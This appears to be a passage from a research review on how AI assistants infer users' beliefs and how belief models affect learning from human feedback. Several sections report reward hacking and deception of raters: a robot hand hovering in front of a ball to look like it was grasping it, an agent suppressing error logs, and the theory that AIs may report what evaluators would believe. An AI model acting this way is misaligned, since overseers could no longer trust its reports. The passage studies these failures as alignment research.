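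Ten turns of history helped more than the instruction did, and most of the improvement came from the first five turns. But the history also contains clues about the problem. With ten turns, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 31 points on solutions and only 14 on describing the user's belief, so inferring the user's belief better probably explains only part of its gain on solutions.

### Relying on a stereotype of the user

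A model that builds a richer picture of the user to avoid taking requests literally can make a different mistake. Zou warns that it "could end up relying on stereotypes of the user" and draw the wrong conclusions about what they need.

General knowledge about a group becomes a harmful stereotype when an observer gives it more weight than the evidence about the individual allows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four out of five Western cooks who ask about dissolving sesame paste think it works like a stock cube, and the fifth knows the paste well and is trying out a soup. One of these cooks mentions that he has been making sesame noodles for years, which someone who knows the paste is ten times as likely to say as someone who is confused. The odds that he is confused fall from 4:1 to 4:10, a probability of about 29%. An assistant that relied only on his being Western would still put the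 probability at 80%, and would explain sesame paste to someone who may already know it well.

None of these studies measured how often models make this mistake with real users, but Ruan and colleagues provide some relevant evidence. They scored how well models described each invented user's background and habits. Even after ten turns of history, none of the four models in the table met more than 56% of the criteria in any subject, which leaves many gaps that a model could fill with assumptions.

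They also tested the effect of giving a model false information about the user. The correct belief and background generally improved the model's solutions, while those of a randomly chosen different user made them worse on average for every model tested. A random mismatch is a cruder error than a stereotype, which is right about some members of the group. But the models did use the false description, so a plausible one could mislead them too. An assistant that remembers its users might then repeat the error in later conversations.

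### Inferring a belief without using it

A model can also infer the right belief and then fail to use it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM* with short stories, such as one in which a shopper picks up a can of crisps with mould inside. They asked models whether she knew about the mould, what she would do next, and whether her behaviour was reasonable. Models that correctly answered that she didn't know could still fail to predict that she would pay for the crisps, or could judge paying to be unreasonable. Similarly, participants in the director game knew what the director couldn't see but reached for the bag anyway.

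*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models act on what their partners know. Several agents share a simulated house, each with private information and a limited number of messages, and they succeed only if they take account of what the others know. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they had all the information. In May 2026, on the harder of two sets of tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three of its attempts. The same models averaged 45.0% on direct questions about what their partners knew. Most of the failures the researchers examined involved poor coordination, such as not passing on something a partner needed.

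The zero partly reflects the test's design. Juneja and colleagues concentrated the harder set on tasks that leading models fail, and they required three successes in a row. On single attempts at the harder tasks, Gemini Pro succeeded 6.7% of the time and scored 63.3% on the questions. On the easier set, it succeeded in 39.2% of attempts but scored only 27.5% on the questions, so there it was better at acting than at reporting beliefs. Which ability is stronger evidently depends on the tasks.

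Models can do well when the task is explicitly about beliefs. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, helped run a test in which players had to give characters particular beliefs by moving objects or sending people into rooms. GPT-5 did better than the human participants. Players had to use belief inference to choose their actions, but the instructions made it clear that the task was about beliefs. An assistant asked for a bug fix or a recipe gets no reminder to consider the user's beliefs.

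The most precise evidence comes from the scheduling part of Yin, Guo and colleagues' October 2026 study. Five people each have a calendar with sixteen slots. Each slot is free, holds an appointment that can move at a cost, or holds one that can't move. Everyone shares their calendar at the start, but two people then learn that one of their movable appointments can't move, and in some versions they tell only one colleague. The model reads the whole story and must say what each person believes about all five calendars. In a separate request, it must write the schedule for five meetings that each person would propose. A proposal counts as subjectively optimal if it has the lowest possible cost given what that person believes, even if it would fail in reality.

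In 91 matched stories, getting people's beliefs right was neither sufficient nor always necessary for a good plan. Claude Opus 5.5 recovered all 455 sets of beliefs, but only 309 of its 455 proposals (67.9%) were subjectively optimal. Qwen3.5-27B got 440 sets right and produced 400 optimal proposals. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B got only 66 sets right but still produced 227 optimal proposals.

To check whether Claude knew what people believed but didn't use it, Yin, Guo and colleagues gave it the correct beliefs along with the scheduling problem. In 335 comparable cases, its optimal proposals rose from 232 to 259 when the beliefs were in ordinary text, and to 283 when they were in symbols, so stating the beliefs helped. Claude still failed in 52 cases with the symbolic version, so part of its problem was finding the optimal schedule. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved all 335 in every condition.

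The test also rarely required planners to consider what each person believed. A planner that ignored beliefs and gave everyone the schedule that was best in reality would have been subjectively optimal in 466 of 485 cases. In the other 19, a person's mistaken belief called for a different plan. Gemini got all 19 right, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each. The 67.9% therefore mostly measures how well Claude schedules meetings. The clearest sign that Claude plans without regard to what people believe comes from nine proposals.

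## How much can longer observation settle?

Longer observation can resolve some ambiguities about a person's beliefs but not others. A few more ordinary requests would show whether the programmer says "reinstall" for every installation. But on a machine with a single environment, her belief about the error message would be as ambiguous after eighty errors as it was after eight. Recent theorems about AI agents make this difference more precise, and some of them also apply to people.

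### Two models of the same patients

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can predict about an AI system in a new setting after unlimited observation in a familiar one. They assume that the system has a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and takes the best action according to that model. Its beliefs are the probabilities that follow from the model, such as a 60% chance that a treatment will work.

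They also assume grounding, meaning the AI is right about the effects of its actions in the familiar setting. This may be reasonable for a system that has tried every action many times and learned from the results. The new setting differs by an intervention, in which something from outside fixes a quantity that used to vary by itself. For example, patients who naturally have a certain blood pressure may also be fitter than others, so a treatment that works for them may not work for patients who have that blood pressure only because of a drug.

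In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can tell which type a patient is. Two of the types naturally have a certain blood pressure, here called the target. A second drug then brings everyone to the target. The table shows which treatments work for each type under two world models the AI might have.

| Type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug (both models) | What works with the drug (first model) | What works with the drug (second model) |
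|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At target | B | B | B |
| 2 | Off target | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Off target | A | B | A |
| 4 | At target | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Off target | Neither | B | A |

Without the drug, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B whichever model it has. With the drug, an AI with the first model expects A to work for 20% of patients and B for 80%, so it still prescribes B. An AI with the second model expects A to work for 80% and B for 40%, so it switches to A.

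Records from before the drug cannot distinguish the two models, because both predict the same frequency for every combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome. Data from another million patients would only make the estimates of those frequencies more precise.

### When an observer can rule an action out

The record still limits what the AI can believe. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, who already have the target blood pressure. A grounded AI must therefore expect A to work for at least 20% of all patients and B for at least 40%. It could expect anything for the other 60%, so its expected success rate with the drug lies between 0.2 and 0.8 for A, and between 0.4 and 1.0 for B.

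An observer can rule out an action if its highest possible value is below the lowest possible value of some alternative. Here, B's lowest value (0.4) is below A's highest (0.8), and A's lowest (0.2) is below B's highest (1.0). The AI could therefore consider either treatment better, so the observer can't rule out either. Bellot and colleagues proved that no other calculation would help, because whenever the test doesn't rule out an action, some world model that fits the record makes that action the best choice.

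The ranges are narrower when the familiar setting resembles the new one. Suppose that 90% of patients had the target blood pressure without the drug, and that 70% of all patients were in that group and helped by B, while 30% were in that group and helped by A. The range for B would be 0.7 to 0.8, and the range for A would be 0.3 to 0.4. The observer could be sure that the AI wouldn't prescribe A, even without knowing which of many world models the AI had.

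The width of each range is the proportion of patients whose blood pressure the drug changes. Observing more patients gives better estimates of where the ranges start, but doesn't change their width.

Bellot and colleagues proved that the bounds get tighter if the AI is also grounded in settings where experimenters have fixed some of the relevant quantities. Vague news widens them. If the AI learns that blood pressure works differently at a new hospital, but not how, the observer can't rule out any action. Some beliefs also remain hidden however long the record is. For example, no record can rule out that the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another sex or race.

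### People who are wrong about familiar things

The programmer's eight errors fit this pattern. Both of her possible beliefs about the error message were grounded while her machine had one environment. Adding a second environment was the intervention that made the two beliefs lead to different actions.

But people are often wrong about familiar settings too. Suppose the programmer restarts her terminal after every installation because she thinks the new package won't work otherwise. She never skips the restart, so she never learns that it is unnecessary. An observer who assumed that she was grounded would conclude that she knew this. Grounding is therefore a bad assumption for an assistant whose job includes finding the user's mistakes.

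It also changes what the observer can learn from outcomes. In the medical example, the observer counted how often each treatment worked and treated the results as the AI's beliefs. For a human doctor, the same counts describe her patients but not necessarily her opinion of the treatments. Bellot and colleagues considered an AI whose probabilities could be wrong by up to 0.1 for any event. They estimated that the worst-case gaps would grow from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the doctor could be wrong by any amount, both gaps would reach −1, the largest possible. The observer could then learn nothing about her beliefs from the outcomes and would have to rely on her choices alone. If she usually prescribed A, she would presumably think A was better for her present patients, but she might still prefer B once they were taking the drug.

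The bounds also depend on what the observer knows about the AI's goal. If the AI's private measure of health were guaranteed to agree with the official one in only 90% of the cases where a patient officially recovered, the worst-case gaps would be −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knew nothing about how the two measures were related, both gaps would be −1.

### What varied goals reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a more hopeful result about agents that can pursue many different goals. The observer knows each goal and can set new ones. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal with up to a certain number of steps to complete in order, its chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible chance. Under these conditions, the agent's choices reveal approximately how likely each action is to lead to each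 result.

The proof relies on either-or goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 30% of the time. The observer tells a robot that it can succeed either by pressing a red button and then opening the gate at most k times in 20 pulls, or by pressing a blue button and then opening it more than k times. When k is 5, the blue option has a 58% chance of success, so a robot that plans well presses blue. When k is 6, the red option has a 61% chance, so it presses red. The observer sees the robot switch at 6 and estimates the probability that a pull opens the gate as 6/20, or 0.3.

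The estimate improves as the goals get deeper. If p is the true probability, n is the greatest depth at which the agent is competent, and δ is the largest fraction by which it falls short of the best possible chance, then

error ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 101 and half that at a depth of 401. In simulations, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average. But they proved that an agent's choices put no useful limits on these probabilities if it pursues only immediate results.

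The agent's goals must vary as well as being deep. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer can learn from an agent that pursues one goal perfectly. If the observer starts with no idea how the environment works, the agent's complete behaviour provides exactly

number of situations × log₂(number of actions)

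bits of information. With 10 situations and 4 actions, that is 20 bits, as much as the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions can provide. Describing where every action leads takes 400 probabilities. Once the observer has seen what the agent does in all ten situations, watching it pursue the same goal for another year adds nothing. A new goal can add up to 20 more bits.

### From the true probabilities to a person's beliefs

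Richens and colleagues' method recovers how the world works, and this matches the model an agent acts on only to the extent that the agent is competent. They point out that the proof also works if the agent is competent by the standards of its own world model, which may be false, and that the observer then recovers that model. A person who thought the lever worked half the time would press blue until k reached 10, and an observer who knew the true probability was 0.3 would see from this that she was mistaken.

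This version is closer to what an assistant needs, but it depends heavily on how well she plans. Few people can work out the odds for 20 pulls in their heads. Someone with no opinion about the lever might also switch at 10 because it is half of 20.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show that competence is a demanding assumption even for machines. They consider agents that always act the same way in the same situation when pursuing the same goal. They prove that any such agent that isn't perfect does far worse than it could on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test an agent on one action and result at a time. If the agent passes, an observer can use its choices to estimate accurately how likely that action is to produce that result. When an agent fails, an observer can invent a false world model that makes its poor choices look good. Lu and colleagues make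 no claim about these failures, because the agent may have a wrong model or may have planned badly with a correct one.

They illustrated this in a maze with 625 squares. When they put a key and a door in places where the agent had passed the tests, it reached both by a nearly perfect route. When they put a pen and paper in places where it had failed, it often got stuck in loops. The tests require the true probabilities, or good estimates of them, so they are easier to use in a simulator than in an office. For an assistant, the larger problem is that the guarantee no longer applies where a person does badly, which is where her false beliefs matter most.

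Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that sometimes act at random and, like people, can't see everything around them. A separate theorem requires far fewer goals but covers only agents that never act at random. In the extended result, the goals still concern the true state of the world, so an agent may achieve one without realising it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned only what the agent could see, it could be perfect at all of them without knowing what was hidden.

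An assistant can't set the programmer hundreds of artificial goals, but her ordinary work may vary enough to help. When she spent an hour backing up her files before an update, she may have feared a 10% chance of losing 20 hours of work or a 1% chance of losing 200. A hundred backups before similar updates would fit both beliefs equally well. But suppose the same update threatens only a small folder, which would take 15 minutes to back up and which she and the assistant both know would take five hours to recreate. Without a backup, she would expect to lose half an hour if she thinks the risk is 10%, but only three minutes if she thinks it is 1%, so she would back up the folder only if she believes the higher figure. The assistant can learn more from this decision than from the hundred backups because it knows how much work she could lose.

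### A million sequences from one language model

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule had a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play 36 characters in a simulated world. Each character combined one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine "belief systems". The researchers then trained other programs to infer the motive and belief system from what a character did. From 1,200,834 behavioural sequences, the programs identified the motive with 98–100% accuracy but the belief system with only 34.0% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

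These "belief systems" are the moral alignments from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which range from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil", not beliefs about facts. The researchers used prompts to give them to one small language model, and no people took part. The result therefore doesn't show that people's wants are easier to infer than their beliefs.

Over three rounds, Starace and Soule lengthened the record by increasing the average number of sequences per episode from about 8 to 90. They also redesigned the world so that encounters that tested a character's values filled 81% of its squares, up from 30%. The accuracy of LSTMs, programs that read a record step by step, still levelled off at 24%. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, reached 34.0%. The record therefore contained information that the LSTMs had failed to extract, so an observer whose accuracy has stopped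 improving may need a better method before more data.

The characters may also have behaved too much alike for any method to tell them apart. In one episode, a prison warden offered a "chaotic evil" character power over helpless prisoners, and the character reported him to the authorities. Starace and Soule suspect that Llama's safety training made such characters kinder than their descriptions. If so, the assigned outlooks were hard to infer partly because they had little effect on what the characters did. A motive such as wealth more directly affected what a character collected.

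### When the predictions barely differ

Longer observation of a behaviour cannot distinguish two belief models that make exactly the same predictions about it. Clifton illustrates this in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of some money and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Suppose she refuses any offer below 20%. She may dislike unfair offers, or she may believe she will play again and want a reputation for toughness, or both. In the first model, refusing an unfair offer is worth 15% of the money to her because she dislikes unfairness, and another 5% because of the future gains she expects. In the second model, these numbers are reversed. Only their sum affects her choices, so no number of such games can distinguish the models.

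The two models predict different behaviour in a game that both players know is the last. The responder's reputation no longer matters, so she will accept any offer above 15% of the money under the first model and any offer above 5% under the second. A proposer who is 90% confident in the second model should offer just over 5%. This gives him a 0.9 chance of keeping about 95% of the money, an average of about 85.5%, while an offer of just over 15%, which she would accept under either model, leaves him with about 85%. If the first model is true, she refuses the lower offer and both get nothing. Watching more of the earlier games would not have prevented this mistake, because both models predict the same behaviour in them.

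Weak identifiability is a milder problem, in which the models make only slightly different predictions. *A Generalized Argmax Theorem* (2022) defines it for statistical estimates, which are the values that score best for fitting the data. A quantity is weakly identified if the score is flat, or nearly flat, around its estimate, so that quite different values fit almost equally well.

For example, the programmer's two possible beliefs about the error message gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 that she would ask for an installation once she had a second environment. If the first belief is true, about six such errors will, on average, raise the odds in its favour by a factor of 100. If the probabilities were instead 0.52 and 0.50, the observer would need about 5,800 errors, which would take 120 years because she meets about four a month.

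Learning can also be slow because of how the observer has set up the problem. *Sharp Analysis of Expectation-Maximization for Weakly Identifiable Models* (2019) discusses models that divide the data into more groups than exist. An assistant would have such a model if it assumed that its users held two different beliefs about an error when they all held the same one. In the cases the paper describes, the estimation error in locating the groups shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of the usual four.

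Even an observer with enough data to detect a tiny difference may not be able to trust it. Suppose the programmer holds the belief that should make her ask for an installation 50% of the time, but a habit the observer doesn't know about raises this to 53%, which is closer to the 52% that the other belief predicts. After 3,000 errors, the odds in favour of the wrong belief would typically have risen by a factor of more than 100. More data would make the observer more confident in its mistake, because the habit shifts her rate by 3 percentage points and the two beliefs' predictions differ by only 2.

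Over thousands of errors, she would probably also learn what the message meant. The early part of the record would then reflect a belief she no longer held. An observer who gave every error equal weight could keep correcting a mistake she had stopped making years before.

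## What happens when a system learns from feedback based on beliefs it has misread?

Suppose the programmer thinks her package is damaged. The assistant reinstalls it, also starts her program from the other environment, and reports that everything now works. She gives a thumbs-up because she is pleased with the reinstallation, which had no effect. A system trained on her feedback may learn to reinstall packages unless it takes into account what she thought had happened.

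Developers use judgements like hers to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a program finds the reward function that best explains their choices, and the AI learns to maximise that reward. This method also infers what people want from what they do, so its inferences depend on what those people believe.

### The hand in front of the ball

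OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early success and an early failure of this method. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. But a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera instead, and the raters approved because on video it appeared to be grasping the ball.

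The raters wanted the hand to grasp an object, and they approved when they thought it had. The training method did not account for their beliefs. It treated their approval as approval of what the hand had actually done, which assumes that they had seen it correctly. To address this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

### What a rating measures

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting a rating to what the rater believes happened. Their human belief model describes each outcome by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and gives each feature a value for the rater. Then

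value of an outcome = sum over features of (amount of the feature present × its value)
rating = sum over features of (amount the rater believes is present × its value)

The system has the ratings and must infer the rater's values from them. Lang and Forré assume that it has also been given the rater's beliefs, and ask what it can then learn about her values. Inferring beliefs and values together from the ratings would raise the same problem as the bets on the husband's recovery.

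Suppose there are two features, grasping and hovering, and the rater's real values for them are g = 10 and h = 0. The system doesn't know these values. The rater sees two pictures, both taken from the front.

| What the hand did | What the rater believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the ball | It grasped the ball | 10 |
| Hovered in front of it | It grasped the ball | 10 |

A system that assumes her beliefs are accurate infers from the first picture that g = 10 and from the second that h = 10. Suppose the hand succeeds in 60% of its attempts to grasp, a failed attempt is worth 0, and the hand can always hover. The system then calculates an expected value of 6 for trying to grasp and 10 for hovering, so it learns to hover.

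A system with the correct belief model reads both ratings as 1 × g + 0 × h = 10. It learns that grasping is worth 10 but nothing about hovering, because h values of −50, 0 and 50 all fit the ratings perfectly. It has avoided the first system's mistake, but it could make a worse one if it guessed that h was 50.

A picture from the side would let the system work out h. If the rater can see that the hand is hovering, she gives it 0, so h = 0. If she instead thinks a grasp and a hover are equally likely, she gives it 5, and the system can still find h = 0 by solving 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × h = 5. She can go on misreading the front view, because the system accounts for her error.

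Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no ambiguity of this kind remains, meaning that any two sets of feature values that would produce the same ratings also give every possible outcome the same value. They prove that a model is complete whenever the features of every possible outcome can be written as a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater has believed she was seeing. With only front views, she has never believed that any hovering took place, so no weighted sum of her beliefs can describe a hover.

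Their example is a person who rates computer code and overlooks a security flaw in one program. If she never notices a flaw in any other program either, her ratings are compatible with her liking security flaws. If she also rates a program that seems the same to her except that she notices a flaw in it, the difference between the two ratings is the value she places on a flaw. Raters can therefore miss some faults as long as they sometimes notice every kind, but they may be unable to do that when an AI's work is far beyond their understanding.

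Prior knowledge of people's values can replace some of the ratings. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a system needs a child's reactions to four stories to learn how much she likes each of four features. If it knows that her liking for scary stories is exactly the opposite of her liking for moral lessons, three stories are enough. Similarly, a system that knew nobody cared about hovering for its own sake wouldn't need the side view.

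### A test with a simulated rater

Before this theory, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler version with a simulated rater who judges an AI's software installation by its log. In one example, the AI can suppress error messages. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a log with no messages, she prefers it to one that reports a failure, and standard training teaches the AI to hide its failures. In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If she is too suspicious of an empty log, the AI learns to produce a long one that proves it did the work, even though she would rather not read it.

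The researchers tried two levels of suspicion in each example. Standard training failed to find the best behaviour in all four cases. When they gave the algorithm the rater's true beliefs, it found the best behaviour in three.

The theory explains these results better than the score of three out of four suggests. In the two cases with the long log, the ratings left no ambiguity about the rater's values, and the algorithm succeeded both times. In the two cases with hidden errors, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the AI had suppressed messages, so her ratings revealed only an average of what those two outcomes were worth to her. The algorithm failed in one of these cases, and the researchers attributed its success in the other to luck. But the researchers had programmed the rater's beliefs, so the test did not measure how well a system could work out a real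 person's beliefs.

### Using a foundation model to represent the rater's beliefs

Nobody can list all the features that a real rater cares about, so Lang and Forré require only that the belief model *cover* the true one, rather than match it exactly. A model covers the true one if, for any values the rater might place on her real features, some values for the model's features reproduce both her ratings and the true value of every outcome. If the covering model is also complete, the system can infer the correct values from her ratings without knowing the true model.

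For example, a model might treat grasping from the left and grasping from the right as separate features. It can still cover the beliefs of a rater who cares only about grasping, by giving both features the same value. But if she has rated only grasps from the right, her ratings don't determine the value of grasping from the left under this model, though they would under the true one. A richer model is more likely to cover the true one, but it needs more varied ratings. Extra detail also doesn't help if the model is wrong about what she sees. If it assumes she recognises the hover from the front, it can't explain why she gave 10 to something worth 0 to her.

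To build a covering model, Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data. A foundation model represents a text or video internally as a long list of numbers, and researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers. Lang and Forré propose running two versions of the model. The first processes the full record of what the AI did, so its numbers represent what really happened. The second processes only what the rater saw, in a way that imitates her understanding, so its numbers represent what she believes happened. The system finds the weights that best turn the second version's numbers into her ratings, then applies the same weights to the first version's numbers to calculate what the AI's behaviour was really worth to her.

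The hard part is making the second version misunderstand things in the same way as the rater. If she only lacks information, withholding the same information from the model may be enough. If she also understands less than the model does, Lang and Forré suggest prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a copy from earlier in its training that might miss the same things she does.

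Withholding information is the most convincing of these, but it could still fail with the robot hand, because a capable model might notice from a shadow that the hand isn't touching the ball. Prompting is riskier because a model's internal numbers sometimes encode that a statement is false even when its output presents the statement as true. If a model prompted to think like the rater answered "grasped" while its internal numbers still represented the hand as hovering, the system would attribute her approval to hovering, as the original training did.

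Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary, and their article contains no experiments. They suggest starting with simulated people whose beliefs are known, and checking whether the second version's internal features match those beliefs. The later household tests described earlier bear on the idea indirectly. Current models differed widely in how well they identified people's outdated beliefs, so the choice of model would matter a great deal. But those tests scored the models' answers, and this method would rely on their internal numbers. In November 2026, Li, Liu and colleagues still objected, in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, that existing ways of modelling an evaluator's beliefs require somebody to specify or measure those beliefs, which is difficult in open-ended tasks. The simulated installer has this limitation. A foundation model could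 remove it, but only if the model imitates the rater accurately, and checking that still requires knowing what some real raters believe.

### When the person lacks the concept

A covering model also has to describe the world in terms that translate into the rater's. Christiano has discussed cases where an AI and a person divide up the world differently. The person may think of a bag as holding a few solid objects, while the AI tracks small parts that can join or separate. The AI may also represent things for which the person has no concept. In one of his examples, the AI models the bacteria in Alice's body, but the person has never heard of bacteria and knows only that Alice is sick.

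This person has no belief about which bacteria Alice has. An observer who described his state of mind by giving a probability to every possible infection would be attributing opinions to him that he has never had. The closest accurate description is that he thinks she is sick, which is compatible with many different infections.

A mismatch between a system's concepts and a rater's can distort what the system learns, even when both are describing the same simple event. Suppose a robot measures how hard its fingers press on a ball, while the rater considers only whether it has grasped the ball and gives any firm grip a 10. If every grip she has rated had a force of one unit, the system may conclude that each unit of force is worth 10, expect a rating of 30 for three units, and crush the ball. Her rating stops rising once the grip is firm, which a simple multiple of the force can't represent.

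Christiano worries more that an AI will learn the wrong way to translate what it knows into human terms than that the translation will lose details. Events that people can't understand mostly matter to them through consequences that they can. The AI could translate its own understanding of events directly, or it could predict what the camera will show and then work out what a person watching would conclude. The two methods agree as long as the camera is reliable. If someone hacks the camera to show a cat in an empty room, an AI using the first method will report that the picture is fake, while one using the second will report that there is a cat in the room. An AI that used the second method to describe the robot hand would tell the raters that the hand had grasped the ball.

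Training might favour the second method because it could be simpler. It needs a model of the world and a model of the person, whereas the first also needs a translation between them, which may be complicated. Christiano admits that this argument isn't solid. One possible remedy is to compare a fake that fools the person with a slightly worse one that doesn't. If the translation switches from "fake" to "real" as soon as the fake is good enough to fool him, it is probably copying his judgement. But Christiano hasn't turned this into a working method.

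An AI can learn to report its evaluator's mistaken beliefs even when both describe the world with the same variables. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study this case for AIs that earn the highest possible reward in any circumstances. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn their pattern, every such AI will report what the evaluator would believe, even where the AI knows better. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some later, the AI may still learn to do this. For example, an engineer might label every program in the training set correctly but miss subtler faults in other programs. An AI that reports whether code works would then earn the same reward in training as one that predicts the engineer's label.

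The second result applies to training methods that depend only on an AI's behaviour and don't favour any among equally successful AIs. A method that examined the AI's internal workings might avoid this result. But the theorems show that an AI can become very good at modelling a rater's beliefs and use that knowledge to win her approval, whereas Lang and Forré wanted to use it to correct for her mistakes.

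### When a belief model makes things worse

A system that misjudges the rater's beliefs can end up further from her values than one that ignores her beliefs. This is a serious objection to the whole approach, and the robot hand example shows when it applies.

The problem is clearest when the rater sees correctly. Suppose OpenAI's white lines work, so that she now gives 10 to a grasp and 0 to a hover. A system that still assumes she takes every hover for a grasp attributes both scores to grasping. With equal numbers of each, its best estimate is that grasping is worth 5, and it learns nothing about hovering. A system with no belief model would get both values right, because it in effect assumes that she sees everything accurately. That assumption is wrong for the front view but correct here.

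Small errors can also matter if the rater's beliefs hardly vary. Lang and colleagues proved that when the ratings leave no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But how small they have to be depends on how close the ratings come to being ambiguous. Suppose the system already knows that grasping is worth 10, and the rater sees a hover from a slight angle. She is 95% sure that it is a grasp and gives it 9.5. If the system thinks she is 99% sure, it has to solve

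0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × h = 9.5

and concludes that hovering is worth −40. Without a belief model, it would have said 9.5. The true value is 0, so a belief that was wrong by four percentage points has produced an error about four times as large as ignoring her beliefs would have. From a clear side view, where she is certain that the hand is hovering, the same four-point mistake would give a value of about −0.4.

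Even a perfectly accurate belief model can do harm if more than one value fits the ratings. Lang and colleagues give a case in which some of the fitting values lead to worse behaviour than doing whatever looks best to the rater. With only front views, for example, a system could assign hovering a value of 50 and never attempt a grasp, whereas a system with no belief model would at least consider a grasp that was certain to succeed as good as a hover. This happens only if the system treats one of the fitting values as known. It could instead treat the value of hovering as unknown and avoid hovering until it had better evidence.

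Another risk is that the system adjusts its account of the rater's beliefs to fit her ratings. Suppose the programmer gives a thumbs-down because the assistant moved her program out of an environment she had set up on purpose. The assistant could conclude that she hadn't understood the improvement, and so learn nothing from her complaint. It would be safer to work out what she probably believes from what she has seen, before looking at her rating.

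The experiments with the simulated installer compared a correct belief model with none, so they don't show how often a wrong one would do worse than having none. So far, a belief model seems most likely to help when there is good independent evidence that raters make a particular mistake, as there was with the robot hand, and when the raters also see some cases clearly.

Correcting the rater's belief, as OpenAI did with the white lines, is sometimes easier than allowing for it. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a system that does this for a person teaching it to sort cards. When her teaching suggests that she is wrong about what the system has learned, it sends her a message with the correct information. The system still needs a belief model to detect her mistake, but if the model is wrong, she only has to read an unnecessary message.

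## What should an assistant ask or do while several attributions remain?

An assistant usually has to respond before it knows which belief led to the user's request. It can act on the most likely belief, do literally what the user asked, or ask a question first. To choose well, it only needs to resolve those differences between belief models that would change which action is best.

### Deciding whether to ask

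Suppose the assistant has narrowed the possible explanations for the programmer's request to three. She may think the package is missing, she may think its files are corrupted, or she may have a separate reason to reinstall it, such as testing installation instructions she is writing for a colleague. The assistant can switch her program to the environment that has the package, reinstall the package as she asked, or ask her a question first. The table gives invented probabilities and values.

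| What lies behind the request | Probability | Switch | Reinstall | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it is missing | 0.7 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| She thinks it is corrupted | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| She has a separate reason | 0.1 | −10 | 10 | 9 |
| Expected value | | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Switching has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. Asking is always worth 9, because it leads to the right action, worth 10, minus 1 for her time and attention. The assistant should therefore ask, even though it is 90% sure switching is right. If p is the probability that she has a separate reason, switching has an expected value of 10 − 20p, so asking is better once p exceeds 5%.

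The assistant doesn't need to know whether she thinks the package is missing or corrupted, because it should switch environments either way. Its reply can correct either belief by telling her that the package is in the other environment and its files are intact.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this reasoning into a rule for AI agents:

value of a question = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

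The agent asks only if the value of asking is greater than the burden on the user. Learning whether the programmer had a separate reason would raise the expected value from 8 to 10, so the question is worth 2. If she were in the middle of something difficult and the burden of an interruption were 3, the assistant should switch without asking.

Dong and colleagues compared their rule with agents that asked a fixed number of questions or kept asking until their confidence passed a threshold. The tasks included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, worth 10. The same improvement in accuracy was therefore worth ten times as much for the diagnosis, which a single confidence threshold can't take into account. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it relied on probabilities from a language model, and errors in them can lead to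 bad decisions. For example, if the assistant gave the programmer's separate reason a probability of 2% when it should have been 10%, it would switch without asking.

People also consider the available options and the consequences of a mistake when they decide whether to ask a question. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 118 people instructions such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated themselves about 20 points out of 100 more likely to ask when there were two options than when there was one. A third option made no further difference. They were also slightly more likely to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

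In another experiment, people imagined being, for example, a bartender whose customer asks what drinks there are. When the menu was long and they didn't know what the customer liked, they tended to ask, but with a short menu they could simply list everything. Similarly, an assistant doesn't need to ask a question if it can easily do something that suits every remaining attribution.

### Choosing a question or a test

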